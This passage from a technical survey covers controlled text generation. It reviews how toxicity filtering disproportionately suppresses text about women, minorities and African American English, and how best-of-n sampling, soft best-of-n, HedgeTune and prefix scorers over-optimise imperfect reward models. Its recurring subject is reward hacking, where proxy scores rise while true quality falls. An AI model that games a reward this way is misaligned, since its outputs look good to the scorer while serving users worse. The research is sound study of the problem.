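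The damage was uneven across groups. The standard model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412, but filtering raised the loss more for sentences about women. Among four American ethnic groups, sentences about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering and the largest increase after it. Loss also rose more on tweets in African American English, which the standard model already predicted worse than tweets in white-aligned English (5.53 against 4.77). The likely cause is bias in the scorer. Perspective API gave 27.9% of the African American English tweets a score above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of the white-aligned tweets.

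The largest coverage losses in the study all come from filtering the training data, not from decoding. When the program always kept the least toxic of four samples, the estimated upper limits on the increase in loss were small and similar, from 0.09 for Asian Americans to 0.13 for female actors. However, Welbl and colleagues proved that loss cannot establish that choosing among samples has little effect on what a model writes about.

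### How a small loss can hide a missing topic

Consider a filter that accepts every text the classifier approves of and accepts any other text with a small probability ε, drawing again after each rejection. If c(x) is the probability of accepting text x, the filtered distribution is

p_filtered(x) = p(x) · c(x) / Z

where Z is the average acceptance probability. Since c(x) is never below ε and Z is never above 1, p_filtered(x) is at least ε · p(x). Taking logarithms and dividing by the number of tokens n gives

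increase in loss per token ≤ −ln(ε) / n

The limit holds for every text, including those the classifier scores as most toxic, and however biased the classifier is. With ε = 0.25 and n = 20, the limit is 0.07, or about 2% of the loss on the sentences about actors. Even so, the filter has made texts the classifier scores as toxic up to four times as rare relative to other texts.

In longer texts, a whole topic can vanish with little increase in the loss per token. With 500-token documents and ε = 10⁻⁸, the loss rises by at most 0.04 per token, even if the share of documents on the topic falls from one in ten to about one in a billion. In a 20-token text, the same filter could add 0.92 per token, which would be hard to miss. A whole-text filter penalises each document once, and averaging spreads that penalty over all the tokens. The filtered model almost never starts a text on the topic, but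 given one, it can still predict each next word about as well as before.

Keeping the least toxic of four samples can also make a text much rarer while barely raising its loss. A text that the classifier rates as more toxic than 90% of samples becomes 250 times rarer, but if it is 100 tokens long, its loss rises by only 0.055 per token. So although large differences in loss between groups are evidence of bias, small differences don't rule it out. Counting how often each group appears in the generated text would be a more direct test.

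### Decoding and dialect

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) provide stronger evidence on decoding in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*. They used GPT-2 Medium to test PPLM, GeDi, retraining on non-toxic text, and keeping the least toxic of ten samples. Their test texts included non-toxic tweets in African American English and versions with the same content in white-aligned English.

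PPLM raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on the white-aligned tweets and 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities. With GeDi, Xu and colleagues also varied the control strength ω. With no steering, perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on white-aligned English. At the strongest setting they plotted, it was almost 400 times as high, so the gap in loss per token had grown by nearly 5. A filter applied to whole texts could hardly produce so large a gap. GeDi applies its penalty at every token, so a bias against a dialect's ordinary words accumulates over the text.

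At GeDi's default strength of 30, perplexity was nearly infinite, and Xu and colleagues used 0.3 for their main comparison. The figure of 400 exaggerates what a user would notice, because a few very improbable tokens can dominate perplexity, so they also had crowdworkers compare 30-token continuations with those of unsteered GPT-2, using 50 prompts in each dialect. All the methods reduced toxicity. More than 80% of annotators found GeDi's text less on topic than GPT-2's, and they preferred it for topicality half as often on prompts in African American English as on white-aligned prompts. In one example, GeDi continued the white-aligned version of a tweet with "so I said that she shouldn't wear" and the African American English version with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u".

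Both studies attribute the problem to the classifiers' training data. Many toxic comments attack minorities, so the names of minority groups appear disproportionately often in toxic training examples. Annotators also misjudge dialect. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews the evidence, including a 2019 experiment by Sap and colleagues in which annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when they knew its likely dialect. Part of the damage to GPT-2 may instead have occurred because the toxicity classifiers were trained on comments, while the test texts were tweets.

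Welbl and colleagues argued that a language model has no identity, so it is not safe for it to use slurs that a group has reclaimed, even if members of the group can. On that view, some of the loss of text is intended, but that would not justify losing an ordinary sentence about a gay couple or a female actor.

### Do current scorers have the same bias?

The best recent evidence on identity terms is mixed. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested three guardrails, models that check text for safety, on sentences from the web. Llama Guard 3 flagged 38.1% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 21.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. For Qwen3Guard, the figures were 68.3% and 43.6%. All three guardrails also flagged mentions of women more often than mentions of men. Two annotators would have kept 91.3% of what the guardrails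 flagged.

These rates should be read with caution because they cover only sentences that at least one older filter had already flagged, and the annotators' sample deliberately included many cases on which the systems gave different results. More importantly, the sentences differed in more than the group they mentioned. The guardrails' flags overlapped considerably with a list of sexual words, so sentences about a group that appears more often in sexual contexts online would be flagged more often even if the group's name had no effect.

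Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, removed that problem by changing only the group's name. They gave four current language models 421 sentence templates, each filled in for seven groups, and asked whether each sentence was hateful. Differences in false alarms between groups largely disappeared. The differences in the full test set came from reclaimed slurs, which the set includes only for some groups. However, two of the models missed hateful sentences about women more often than the same sentences about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. Steering with either of these models as the scorer would leave more misogyny in the output.

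The two results are compatible. Wang and Song tested larger general-purpose models on short, artificial sentences, and only 96 of the templates were harmless. Stranisci and colleagues tested guardrails of 8 billion parameters on real text. A decoding procedure works with whatever the base model writes, so a scorer unaffected by the word "transgender" in a template could still suppress the contexts in which people use it.

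A great deal depends on which model does the scoring. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, found that Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model from 2024, flagged 85% of harmless items when used as a moderator, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% but missed 54% of harmful ones. Dedicated guardrails raised fewer false alarms than general-purpose models, though several missed more harm outside the categories they were built for. Reclaimed slurs are still difficult for every kind of system. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, compared eight models with the judgements of community members on 300 posts. None agreed with them reliably, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. (Some guardrails return only "safe" or "unsafe", which the study had to translate into "reclaimed" or "derogatory", so part of the disagreement may reflect other content in the posts.)

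Dialect bias has persisted in several kinds of scorer. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested filters that check prompts for image generators. African American English raised one filter's detection rate by 18.75 percentage points more than equally large random typos did. Another filter showed almost no such gap for Indian English, so unfamiliar grammar alone does not seem to explain the result. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), a popular emotion classifier wrongly detected anger in 25% of tweets in general American English and 60% of those in African American English. Using that classifier to steer text away from anger would presumably also steer it away from African American English.

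The evidence on reward models is more mixed. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models and found that their agreement with human preferences fell by 4 percentage points on average when software had translated the texts into African American English. All 17 scored the translated replies lower than the originals. But the translations were only moderately natural, and the models disagreed on pairs written by people. Six scored the mainstream version significantly higher, nine scored the African American version higher, and two showed no significant difference. Those pairs had no prompt, which is unusual input for a reward model.

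Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, also found a bias against identity terms. They had ten reward models score thousands of items as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, and compared the rankings with votes from a public website. "Black people" ranked about 203rd among the voters and 6,591st on average among the models. The voters were not a representative sample, and a one-phrase answer is an odd test of a reward model. Still, Christian, Kirk and colleagues plausibly suggest that training for harmlessness may teach a reward model to avoid any mention of a group that often appears in abusive text.

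None of these studies steers a language model's output, and there appears to be no recent repeat of Xu and colleagues' dialect test with current decoding methods. The usual evaluation would not reveal the problem. For example, *Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing* (2025) tested a new sampler by generating 20-token continuations of 1,000 prompts from the collection that Welbl and colleagues used. It measured toxicity with the steering classifier and Perspective API, and found less toxicity than its baselines with no loss of fluency. A sampler that had stopped mentioning gay people could get the same results. Researchers will also soon need to replace Perspective API, whose last day is 31 December 2026 according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

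## Choosing the best of many samples: quality rises, then falls

Best-of-n is the simplest way to steer with a scorer. The program draws n complete texts from the base model, scores them all and returns the one with the highest proxy score. Xu and colleagues used it to keep the least toxic of ten samples. The method needs no gradients or access to the model's internals. Since the base model writes every candidate, best-of-n cannot force a text into the loops and stray fragments that overly strong gradients or reweighting cause. Its only setting is n, which sets the search effort.

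### How far selection can move the output

Best-of-n uses only the order in which the scorer ranks the texts. One number therefore describes each text well enough: its score rank u, the share of the base model's output that scores lower. If no two texts tie, a random sample is equally likely to have any rank from 0 to 1. The best of n samples has a rank below u only if all n samples do, which happens with probability uⁿ. Its rank therefore has the probability density n uⁿ⁻¹, compared with a density of 1 for a random sample, and the KL divergence between the two is

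D = ∫₀¹ n uⁿ⁻¹ log(n uⁿ⁻¹) du = log n + (n − 1) · (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

where −1/n is the average of log u for the winning text. This gives 1.40 for n = 10, 3.62 for n = 100 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. Each further unit of divergence takes about 2.7 times as many samples, so it soon becomes too expensive to move further from the base model. The density also never exceeds n, which means that best-of-n makes any given text at most n times as likely as before.

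This formula is only an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024), although researchers had long treated it as exact. Suppose a base model can give just two answers, each half the time. Best-of-n returns the worse one with probability 1/2ⁿ, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when every possible text is improbable, which is usually true for long texts but not for one-word answers. If no text has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, which is about 0.002 for n = 1,000 and δ = one in a billion.

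The divergence is much larger in the opposite direction. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives a bound of n − 1 − log n for the divergence of the base model from best-of-n. This direction is sensitive to texts that selection makes less likely. With n = 10, a middle-ranked text becomes about 50 times rarer than under the base model.

| Samples | KL divergence from the base model, at most | Reverse divergence, at most | Wins against one random sample, by the proxy score, at most |
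|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 6.7 | 90.9% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 94.4 | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 992.1 | 99.9% |

The last column is n/(n + 1), another bound from Beirami and colleagues. Choosing the best of ten samples already achieves most of the possible wins, as measured by the scorer itself.

### Fluent candidates, wrong winner

A small divergence does not prevent over-optimisation, because the texts with the highest scores gain the most probability. At n = 1,000, a text at the very top of the ranking becomes 1,000 times as likely, even if it is there because of a scoring error. Starting from fluent candidates doesn't help, since a fluent answer can still be wrong or irrelevant.

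Gao and colleagues give an example with the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A scorer of only 12 million parameters chose among a base model's answers. With one sample, the answer was a ramble about mussels. With ten, the scorer picked "A sponge". With 100 and again with 1,000, it picked a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, grammatical but no answer to the riddle. The scorer's own score, the proxy, rose from 0.23 for the sponge to 0.90 for the tornado, while the gold score, their stand-in for true quality, fell from 0.48 to −0.34.

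At 30,000 samples, the selected sample was a sentence about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. The curve for a single question is therefore erratic, and a clear pattern appears only in averages over many questions. The gold scorer rated the pothole answer above the sponge answer, so it also makes mistakes.

### The founding experiment

Gao and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, as the gold scorer. A 1.2-billion-parameter base model generated pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the answer with the higher gold score was always labelled as preferred. This produced 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train proxy scorers with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then ran best-of-n with each proxy and recorded the gold score of the answer that the proxy scored highest.

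As n rose, the average gold score first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and the base model's average gold score set to zero, the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd)

fitted well. They used the square root because, for small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so its root behaves more like a distance. The coefficient α is the initial rate of improvement, and β determines how fast the losses build up. They chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, then tested it on up to 60,000, where it still held. The proxy score kept rising, and they found no formula that fitted it satisfactorily.

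The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, which is zero at d = α/(2β). The peak is therefore at a KL divergence of α²/(4β²), and its height is α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper gives the height as α/(2β), which is the value of d at the peak.) The gain returns to zero at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak.

The decline is very slow in terms of samples. For illustration, take α = 1 and β = 0.25, which are invented values:

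| Samples | KL divergence | Gain, αd | Loss, βd² | Net change in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.35 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.48 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 2.50 | 0.66 |

Quality peaks at about 147 samples and would fall back to the base model's level only at some 24 million. Best-of-n over-optimises gradually because the divergence from the base model grows so slowly with n. Ten samples already give 83% of the maximum gain, with 7% of the computation needed to reach the peak.

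### Larger scorers and more data

Both coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size, roughly in line with the logarithm of the parameter count. Larger proxies had a smaller β and higher peak gold scores. Halving β while α stays the same doubles the height of the peak and quadruples the divergence at which it occurs, so a better proxy allows more search before quality falls.

More training data also raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons didn't change it. There was weak evidence that a proxy's error on held-out comparisons predicts how well it withstands optimisation, whether a low error comes from a larger proxy or from more data.

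A larger base model did not over-optimise sooner. When Gao and colleagues replaced the 1.2-billion-parameter model with one of 6 billion, the answers were better from the start and improved less through selection. The divergence at which the gold score peaked and the gap between proxy and gold scores were nearly the same for both models.

All the scorers came from the GPT-3 family, so the proxies may have had more in common with the gold scorer than a model trained on human judgements would have with people. The experiment also leaves out any difference between what labellers choose and what users want. Both simplifications probably make over-optimisation look milder than it would be with human labels.

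Gao and colleagues found no tidy rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their simplified model, the true quality of each text is an independent Gaussian draw with standard deviation σ. If training used M comparisons and the divergence may not exceed K, the average gain in true quality is at most

σ √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

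where p is the share of texts that are relevant to a given prompt. The reason for the second limit is that M comparisons involve at most 2M texts, about 2pM of them relevant, and in this model the data carry no information about any other text. The best of 2pM Gaussian draws lies roughly σ√(2 log 2pM) above the average, so even a perfect reading of the data could do no better.

They tested the prediction with a gold scorer of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts. As the number of comparisons, M, grew from 600 to 300,000, the highest gold score that best-of-n reached grew in line with √(log M). For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M. A plain log M explained 99.0%, so the exact form remains uncertain. The pattern held even when random noise changed a third of the labels.

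Returns from data therefore diminish quickly. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), increasing the number of comparisons, M, from 30,000 to 300,000 would raise it by 11%. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the divergence budget grow with log M. The divergence of best-of-n is about log n − 1, so the number of samples, n, could then grow in proportion to M. A more cautious bound in the same paper would allow n to grow only in proportion to √M.

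### Does quality always turn down?

Khalaf and colleagues gave the turning point a formal definition. Consider a selection method with one setting, such as n, where a higher setting raises both the average proxy score and the KL divergence. Reward hacking occurs if there is a setting beyond which true quality is always lower than at that setting. The hacking threshold is the point where this decline begins. (The paper's wording asks for the largest such setting, but once quality is falling steadily, every later setting qualifies too, so only the smallest one marks the peak.)

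Their theorem concerns the average true quality of the winner. With q(u) for the average true quality of texts at score rank u, this is

V(n) = ∫₀¹ q(u) · n uⁿ⁻¹ du

The theorem requires true quality to be bounded, as ratings on a fixed scale are, and requires that raising the setting shift probability steadily towards higher ranks. Best-of-n meets the second condition because increasing the number of samples from n₁ to n₂ multiplies the density at rank u by (n₂/n₁) · u^(n₂−n₁), which increases with u. Under these conditions, V changes direction at most once.

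As stated, the theorem is too general. Suppose that texts in the bottom half of the ranking and those between ranks 0.9 and 0.99 have quality 1, and all others have quality 0. This measure is bounded, and the winner's average quality is V(n) = 0.5ⁿ + 0.99ⁿ − 0.9ⁿ. It has two turning points, falling from 0.59 at n = 1 to 0.37 at n = 3, rising to 0.71 at n = 25, and then falling towards zero. Gui and colleagues supply the missing condition by proving that V(n) cannot have more turning points than q(u). A single peak in quality across the ranking therefore guarantees at most one peak across n.

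With that condition added, there are four possible regimes, which depend on whether quality rises or falls with score at the two ends of the ranking:

| Regime | Quality near the bottom of the ranking | Quality near the top | Effect of more samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Rises with score | Rises with score | Always helps |
| Reward hacking | Rises with score | Falls with score | Helps, then harms |
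| "Reward grokking" | Falls with score | Rises with score | Harms, then helps |
| Immediate decline | Falls with score | Falls with score | Always harms |

If better texts get higher scores all the way up the ranking, drawing more samples never lowers true quality. The theorem that Khalaf and colleagues titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking" therefore does not imply that optimisation must eventually exploit every scorer.

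Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of scorer and task, and only one showed a clear rise and fall within 32 samples. With Eurus-RM-7B on a programming task, correctness peaked at two samples and then dropped by 5.9 percentage points. Three other scorers lowered correctness on the same task as soon as there were two samples to choose from. By 32 samples, Starling-7B had lowered it by 16.5 points, InternLM2-7B by 17.1 and the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron by 7.6.

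On the same task, quality can fall with one scorer but not with another. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that quality rises and then falls on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but Gui and colleagues found no significant fall there with four reward models and up to 256 samples.

The input format also matters. When Gui and colleagues gave the reward model Tulu-3 8B the answers to harder mathematics problems without the questions, correctness peaked at 4 samples instead of 64 and had fallen by six points at 256. It did not fall significantly when they kept the usual conversation format and masked only the question's text, so part of the failure may have come from the unusual format rather than from the missing question.

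### Choosing less greedily

Soft best-of-n, which Mayrink Verdun and colleagues introduced in 2025, also draws n samples but chooses among them at random, favouring high scores. It selects text xᵢ with probability

exp(λ r(xᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(λ r(xⱼ))

Suppose three candidates score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.50. At λ = 0, each has a one-in-three chance of being chosen. At λ = 10, the chances are 62%, 37% and 1%, so the second candidate is still chosen often but the third rarely is. At λ = 100, the top candidate is chosen 99% of the time, almost as in ordinary best-of-n. As the number of samples n grows, the distribution of the chosen sample approaches the tilted distribution with control strength λ. Raising n at a fixed λ therefore makes the approximation more accurate but does not keep strengthening the steering.

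This helps against small overestimates but does little about a faulty text whose score is far above the rest, because the exponential makes that text almost certain to be chosen. Replacing the scores with ranks between 0 and 1, as Khalaf and colleagues do when they tune the method, limits that advantage.

The first test used a proxy with an artificial fault. A language model wrote 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post, and scores from a trained reward model served as their true quality. The proxy matched true quality except among the top-scoring summaries, which it ranked in reverse order. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with the best λ was about 10% more likely than ordinary best-of-n to choose a summary at least 10% better than a random one, from around 50 samples onwards.

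A second experiment used scorers with natural faults. These were small reward models trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a stronger reward model, with either no label noise or 25% wrong labels. Each scorer ranked 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Over-optimisation was worse with noisy labels and with less data. With a well-chosen λ, true quality rose to the same peak as with ordinary best-of-n and then stayed nearly flat instead of falling. Some scorers lowered true quality from the start, so the best choice was λ = 0, which selects an answer at random. With others, trained on 20,000 or 80,000 noisy comparisons, true quality was flat or fell at first and rose only at high n.

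Gains elsewhere have been modest. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested soft selection among 75 candidates on robot-control models. With under-responsive dynamics, the share of tasks completed safely rose from 48.7% to 53.0%, and violations fell from 7.8% to 5.2%. With over-responsive dynamics, safe completion rose from 47.8% to 52.2% using half the selection strength. No single strength was best for both measures under every type of error.

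Soft best-of-n has two settings to tune, n and λ. Khalaf and colleagues therefore proposed Best-of-Poisson, which has one. The program draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, generates that many texts and keeps the one with the highest score. On average it uses μ + 1 samples. The chance that the winner's rank is below u is

u · e^(−μ(1−u))

Best-of-Poisson varies the number of samples, which turns the power uⁿ into an exponential. The tilted distribution has the same form when ranks serve as scores, and the two distributions are nearly identical. The tilted distribution has the lowest possible KL divergence for a given average proxy rank, and Best-of-Poisson's is at most 0.007 higher. Best-of-Poisson is an efficient way to apply a chosen control strength, but it doesn't prevent over-optimisation. In the experiments, the true quality of its outputs also rose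 and then fell as μ increased.

### Finding the threshold

HedgeTune, from the same paper, looks for the setting at which true quality peaks. It takes a sample of texts with both proxy scores and true-quality labels, converts the proxy scores to ranks, and finds where a small increase in the setting would neither help nor harm. For best-of-n, differentiating V(n) gives the condition

∫₀¹ q(u) (1 + n log u) uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

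which a standard root-finding routine solves. For soft best-of-n, the condition is that rank and true quality have zero average covariance among the candidates, weighted by their chance of selection. As long as the higher-ranked of the likely winners are also the better ones, it pays to raise λ.

In one of the paper's examples, true quality is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), where u is the score's percentile written as a fraction, and is scaled so that the best text has quality 1. Quality rises up to the 92nd percentile and falls steeply above it. Average quality under best-of-n is proportional to n/((n + 12)(n + 13)), which peaks at n = √156, or about 12.5. The average is 0.19 for a single sample, 0.68 for 12 or 13 samples, 0.27 for 100, and 0.03 for 1,000.

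The method's main limitation is that it needs labels of true quality. Khalaf and colleagues describe the labelling as a one-time calibration and suggest using a stronger language model or a more expensive reward model as the judge. The tuned setting is then only as good as that judge. The labels must also cover the highest-scoring texts, because at n = 1,000, half of all winners come from the top 0.07% of scores. A random sample of 1,000 labelled texts would include, on average, less than one text from that range.

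Soft best-of-n is also not guaranteed to have a single solution, because the theorem about turning points does not apply to it. Khalaf and colleagues ran into numerical instability with it. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) points out that HedgeTune needs validation data for each dataset. A setting that suits one kind of question may be wrong for another.

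### Stopping early

The most direct defence is to draw fewer samples, which also saves computation. If true quality has a single peak, stopping there avoids the decline. Gui and colleagues show that in this case it is enough to stop at the first n where one more sample brings no improvement. With "reward grokking", the same rule would stop at a single sample and miss the later gains.

A penalty on KL divergence can have much the same effect as stopping training early. When Gao and colleagues trained a model by reinforcement learning with penalties of different sizes, its gold score depended only on its divergence from the original model. A larger penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence. At a given divergence, the penalised runs had higher proxy scores but no better gold scores. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this result might be sensitive to the training settings.

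Gui and colleagues tested early stopping on real scorers by splitting each task's data in two. They used one half to check whether the top four of 32 answers were worse than average and, if so, to choose a limit on n below 32. They then measured the effect on the other half. Across all 65 combinations of scorer and task, the limit raised correctness by an average of 0.85 percentage points compared with always choosing from 32. Soft best-of-n raised it by 0.68 points. In the six combinations where the top answers were worse than average, both methods raised it by 9.2 points. Soft best-of-n's random selection among the high scorers therefore had no advantage over a smaller n.

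This check also needs labels. The spread of the scores alone did not help predict which scorers would benefit from a limit. Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted this almost as well as the check on the top answers, so a developer who already has that figure may not need a special test. In either case, the result holds only up to the number of samples tested.

How bad best-of-n looks depends partly on the measure used. Most of this research uses average true quality, but Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue for win rate, the share of comparisons in which the chosen text beats another. Reward models learn from such comparisons, and a few very bad outputs affect a win rate less than they affect an average. Best-of-n is still open to reward hacking when judged by win rate, but they propose a simple variant that provably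 removes it. Several methods designed to improve the average are suboptimal for win rate.

Stopping early doesn't correct the scorer's mistakes, and it misses any better texts that a larger search would have found. Other defences aim to keep a larger search useful. Ensembles and the pessimistic method called caution change the scores, while InferenceTimePessimism keeps the scores but doesn't always choose the highest-scoring text.

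## Searching with a scorer that judges unfinished text

Best-of-n scores each text only when it is complete, so it uses as much computation on bad texts as on good ones. A program that scored unfinished texts could drop the bad ones early. Suppose a correct answer is 20 tokens long and the base model chooses the right token half the time at each position. Only about one complete sample in a million would be correct, but with a perfect scorer for unfinished text, the program would need about two tries per token.

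Beginnings are hard to judge, though. People usually label complete texts, so a scorer may have been trained without any unfinished ones. Each choice also limits what can follow. A program that drops the only promising beginning cannot recover it later, however well the scorer rates finished text.

The score of an unfinished text, or prefix, has to be a forecast of how the finished text will score. For exact sampling from the tilted distribution, it would be the average of exp(λr) over the base model's completions of the prefix, which *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) calls the prefix's value. Practical methods use learned estimates of this value.

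An ordinary reward model does not supply such an estimate. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that a reward model trained only on pairs of complete answers may give prefixes any scores, because the training loss depends only on the scores of complete answers. For example, a model could score every complete answer correctly and every prefix zero. A program that used this model to choose tokens would not steer the base model until the last token. A trained network's prefix scores are unlikely to be that useless, but its training does not ensure that they are accurate.

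### Reward-Augmented Decoding

Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, avoided this problem by training their scorer on every prefix of each labelled text, as FUDGE had done with a classifier. Their method, RAD, predicts a graded score between 0 and 1. For a text of l tokens with the label r̂, the training loss is

loss = Σ t (r_t − r̂)² / (1 + 2 + … + l)

where r_t is the score the model gives to the first t tokens. The factor t makes errors on longer prefixes count for more. In a 20-token text, the full text has 20 times the weight of the first token.

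To choose a token, RAD takes the base model's k likeliest candidates, adds each one to the text and scores the results. It then samples from

p_new = softmax(z + βρ)

where z contains the candidates' log-probabilities (up to a constant), ρ contains their scores and β is the control strength. This multiplies each token's probability by exp(βρ) and rescales. At β = 10, a score advantage of 0.1 gives a token a factor of 2.7. At β = 300, an advantage of just 0.01 gives it a factor of 20. The toxicity scorer's typical error on test comments was about 0.12, although its errors on texts that differ by one token probably cancel to a large extent.

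Deng and Raffel steered GPT-2 Large away from toxicity on 10,000 harmless prompts, generating 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each. The table shows how often Perspective API rated at least one of the 25 continuations as toxic. The RAD rows use k = 20.

| Method | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity | Distinct two-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 25.7% | 11.3 | 0.85 |
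| RAD, β = 10 | 7.6% | 12.5 | 0.81 |
| RAD, β = 100 | 0.5% | 13.7 | 0.81 |
| RAD, β = 300 | 0.1% | 20.0 | 0.76 |
| DExperts | 2.1% | 32.4 | 0.84 |

Toxicity fell steeply up to β = 100, with little loss of fluency. Beyond that, fluency and variety worsened, and there was almost no toxicity left to remove. Part of RAD's advantage in perplexity comes from its short list of candidates. With k = 50 candidates instead of 20, perplexity at β = 300 was 33 for the same toxicity.

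The trade-off was worse when RAD had to write positive continuations of negative prompts. Raising β from 10 to 20 increased the share of positive texts by 15 percentage points and perplexity by 1.7. Raising it from 50 to 60 added only two points but raised perplexity by 3.3. All the measures were automatic, and they may overstate RAD's success because the classifier that judged whether texts were positive was trained on a set of film reviews that was also in the training data of RAD's scorer.

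The same toxicity scorer worked less well with a different base model. At β = 100, LLaMA 65B still produced a toxic continuation for 8.1% of prompts, down from 21.5%. Deng and Raffel suspected that this was because LLaMA divides text into tokens differently from the scorer, so the scorer received word fragments in unfamiliar combinations. Steering LLaMA 65B added about 3% to the computation.

### What a prefix score aims at

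With a squared loss, the best score for a prefix is the average label of the training texts that begin with it. Exact sampling requires the average of exp(λr) instead, which can be very different. Suppose one prefix always leads to a score of 0.5, and another leads to 0 or 1 with equal probability. Both average 0.5, so RAD gives them the same score. At λ = 10, the exact weights are e⁵, or about 148, for the first prefix and (1 + e¹⁰)/2, or about 11,000, for the second. The average is also taken over the training texts, which may continue a prefix quite differently from the base model.

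Rashid and colleagues criticised RAD's squared loss for weakening the connection to the tilted distribution. They kept the usual pairwise loss for reward models and applied it to prefixes of equal length. If people preferred answer A to answer B, they treated the first i tokens of A as better than the first i tokens of B, for every i. They concede that people could hardly make such comparisons directly, but the scores still have a clear meaning. With unlimited data, the difference between two prefixes' scores determines how often people prefer a text that begins with one to a text that begins with the other.

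Even this scorer does not aim at a single distribution over complete texts. Rashid and colleagues proved that the probability of the next token is proportional to

π_i(y₁, …, y_i) / π_{i−1}(y₁, …, y_{i−1})

where π_i is the tilted distribution over prefixes of length i. For a single target, both parts of the ratio would have to come from the same distribution. Here each length has its own, a compromise that Rashid and colleagues accepted to keep the calculation feasible. In their experiments, the method beat two earlier ways of steering with prefix scores and performed about as well as fine-tuning the base model on people's preferences.

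### Beam search over the steps of a solution

For mathematics problems, the natural unit to score is a reasoning step rather than a token. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution, whereas an ordinary reward model scores only the result. Beam search keeps several partial solutions, extends each in several ways, and uses the PRM's scores to drop all but the best ones.

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, compared beam search with best-of-n on 500 competition problems from the MATH benchmark, using a version of Google's PaLM 2. They first trained a process reward model (PRM) on a public dataset of human judgements about steps, but even best-of-n easily exploited it. They suspected this was because GPT-4, rather than PaLM 2, had written the solutions in that dataset. They then labelled steps automatically by having the base model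 complete the solution many times from each step. A step's score therefore estimates the base model's chance of reaching the right answer from there.

With a budget of N, their beam search works as follows:

1. The base model writes N versions of the first step.
2. The PRM scores them, and the program keeps the best N/M.
3. The base model writes M versions of the next step for each one kept, which makes N partial solutions again.
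4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 until the solutions are complete, or for at most 40 rounds.

The program adds up the PRM's scores for all solutions that reach the same answer and picks the answer with the highest total. Best-of-n used the same rule.

With small budgets, beam search clearly beat best-of-n. As the budget grew towards 256, its advantage shrank, and it often fell behind. A third method, lookahead search, had the base model write up to three further steps before the PRM scored a candidate. This should have made the scores more accurate, but lookahead search generally did worst with the same budget. Snell and colleagues blamed exploitation of the PRM, which is more likely with a stronger search. The extra steps also used some of the budget, and the comparison does not separate the two causes.

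The results depended on difficulty, which Snell and colleagues measured by how often the base model solved each question in 2,048 attempts. In the two easiest of five groups, beam search got worse as its budget rose, while best-of-n did not. In the next two, beam search consistently beat best-of-n. In the hardest group, no method made much progress. They argue that the PRM already judges most candidates for an easy question correctly, so further search mainly amplifies irrelevant features that the PRM happens to score highly, whereas on harder questions the base model seldom finds the answer unaided and benefits from guidance. In some cases, choosing the method by difficulty nearly matched best-of-n with a quarter of the computation, not counting the computation used to estimate difficulty.

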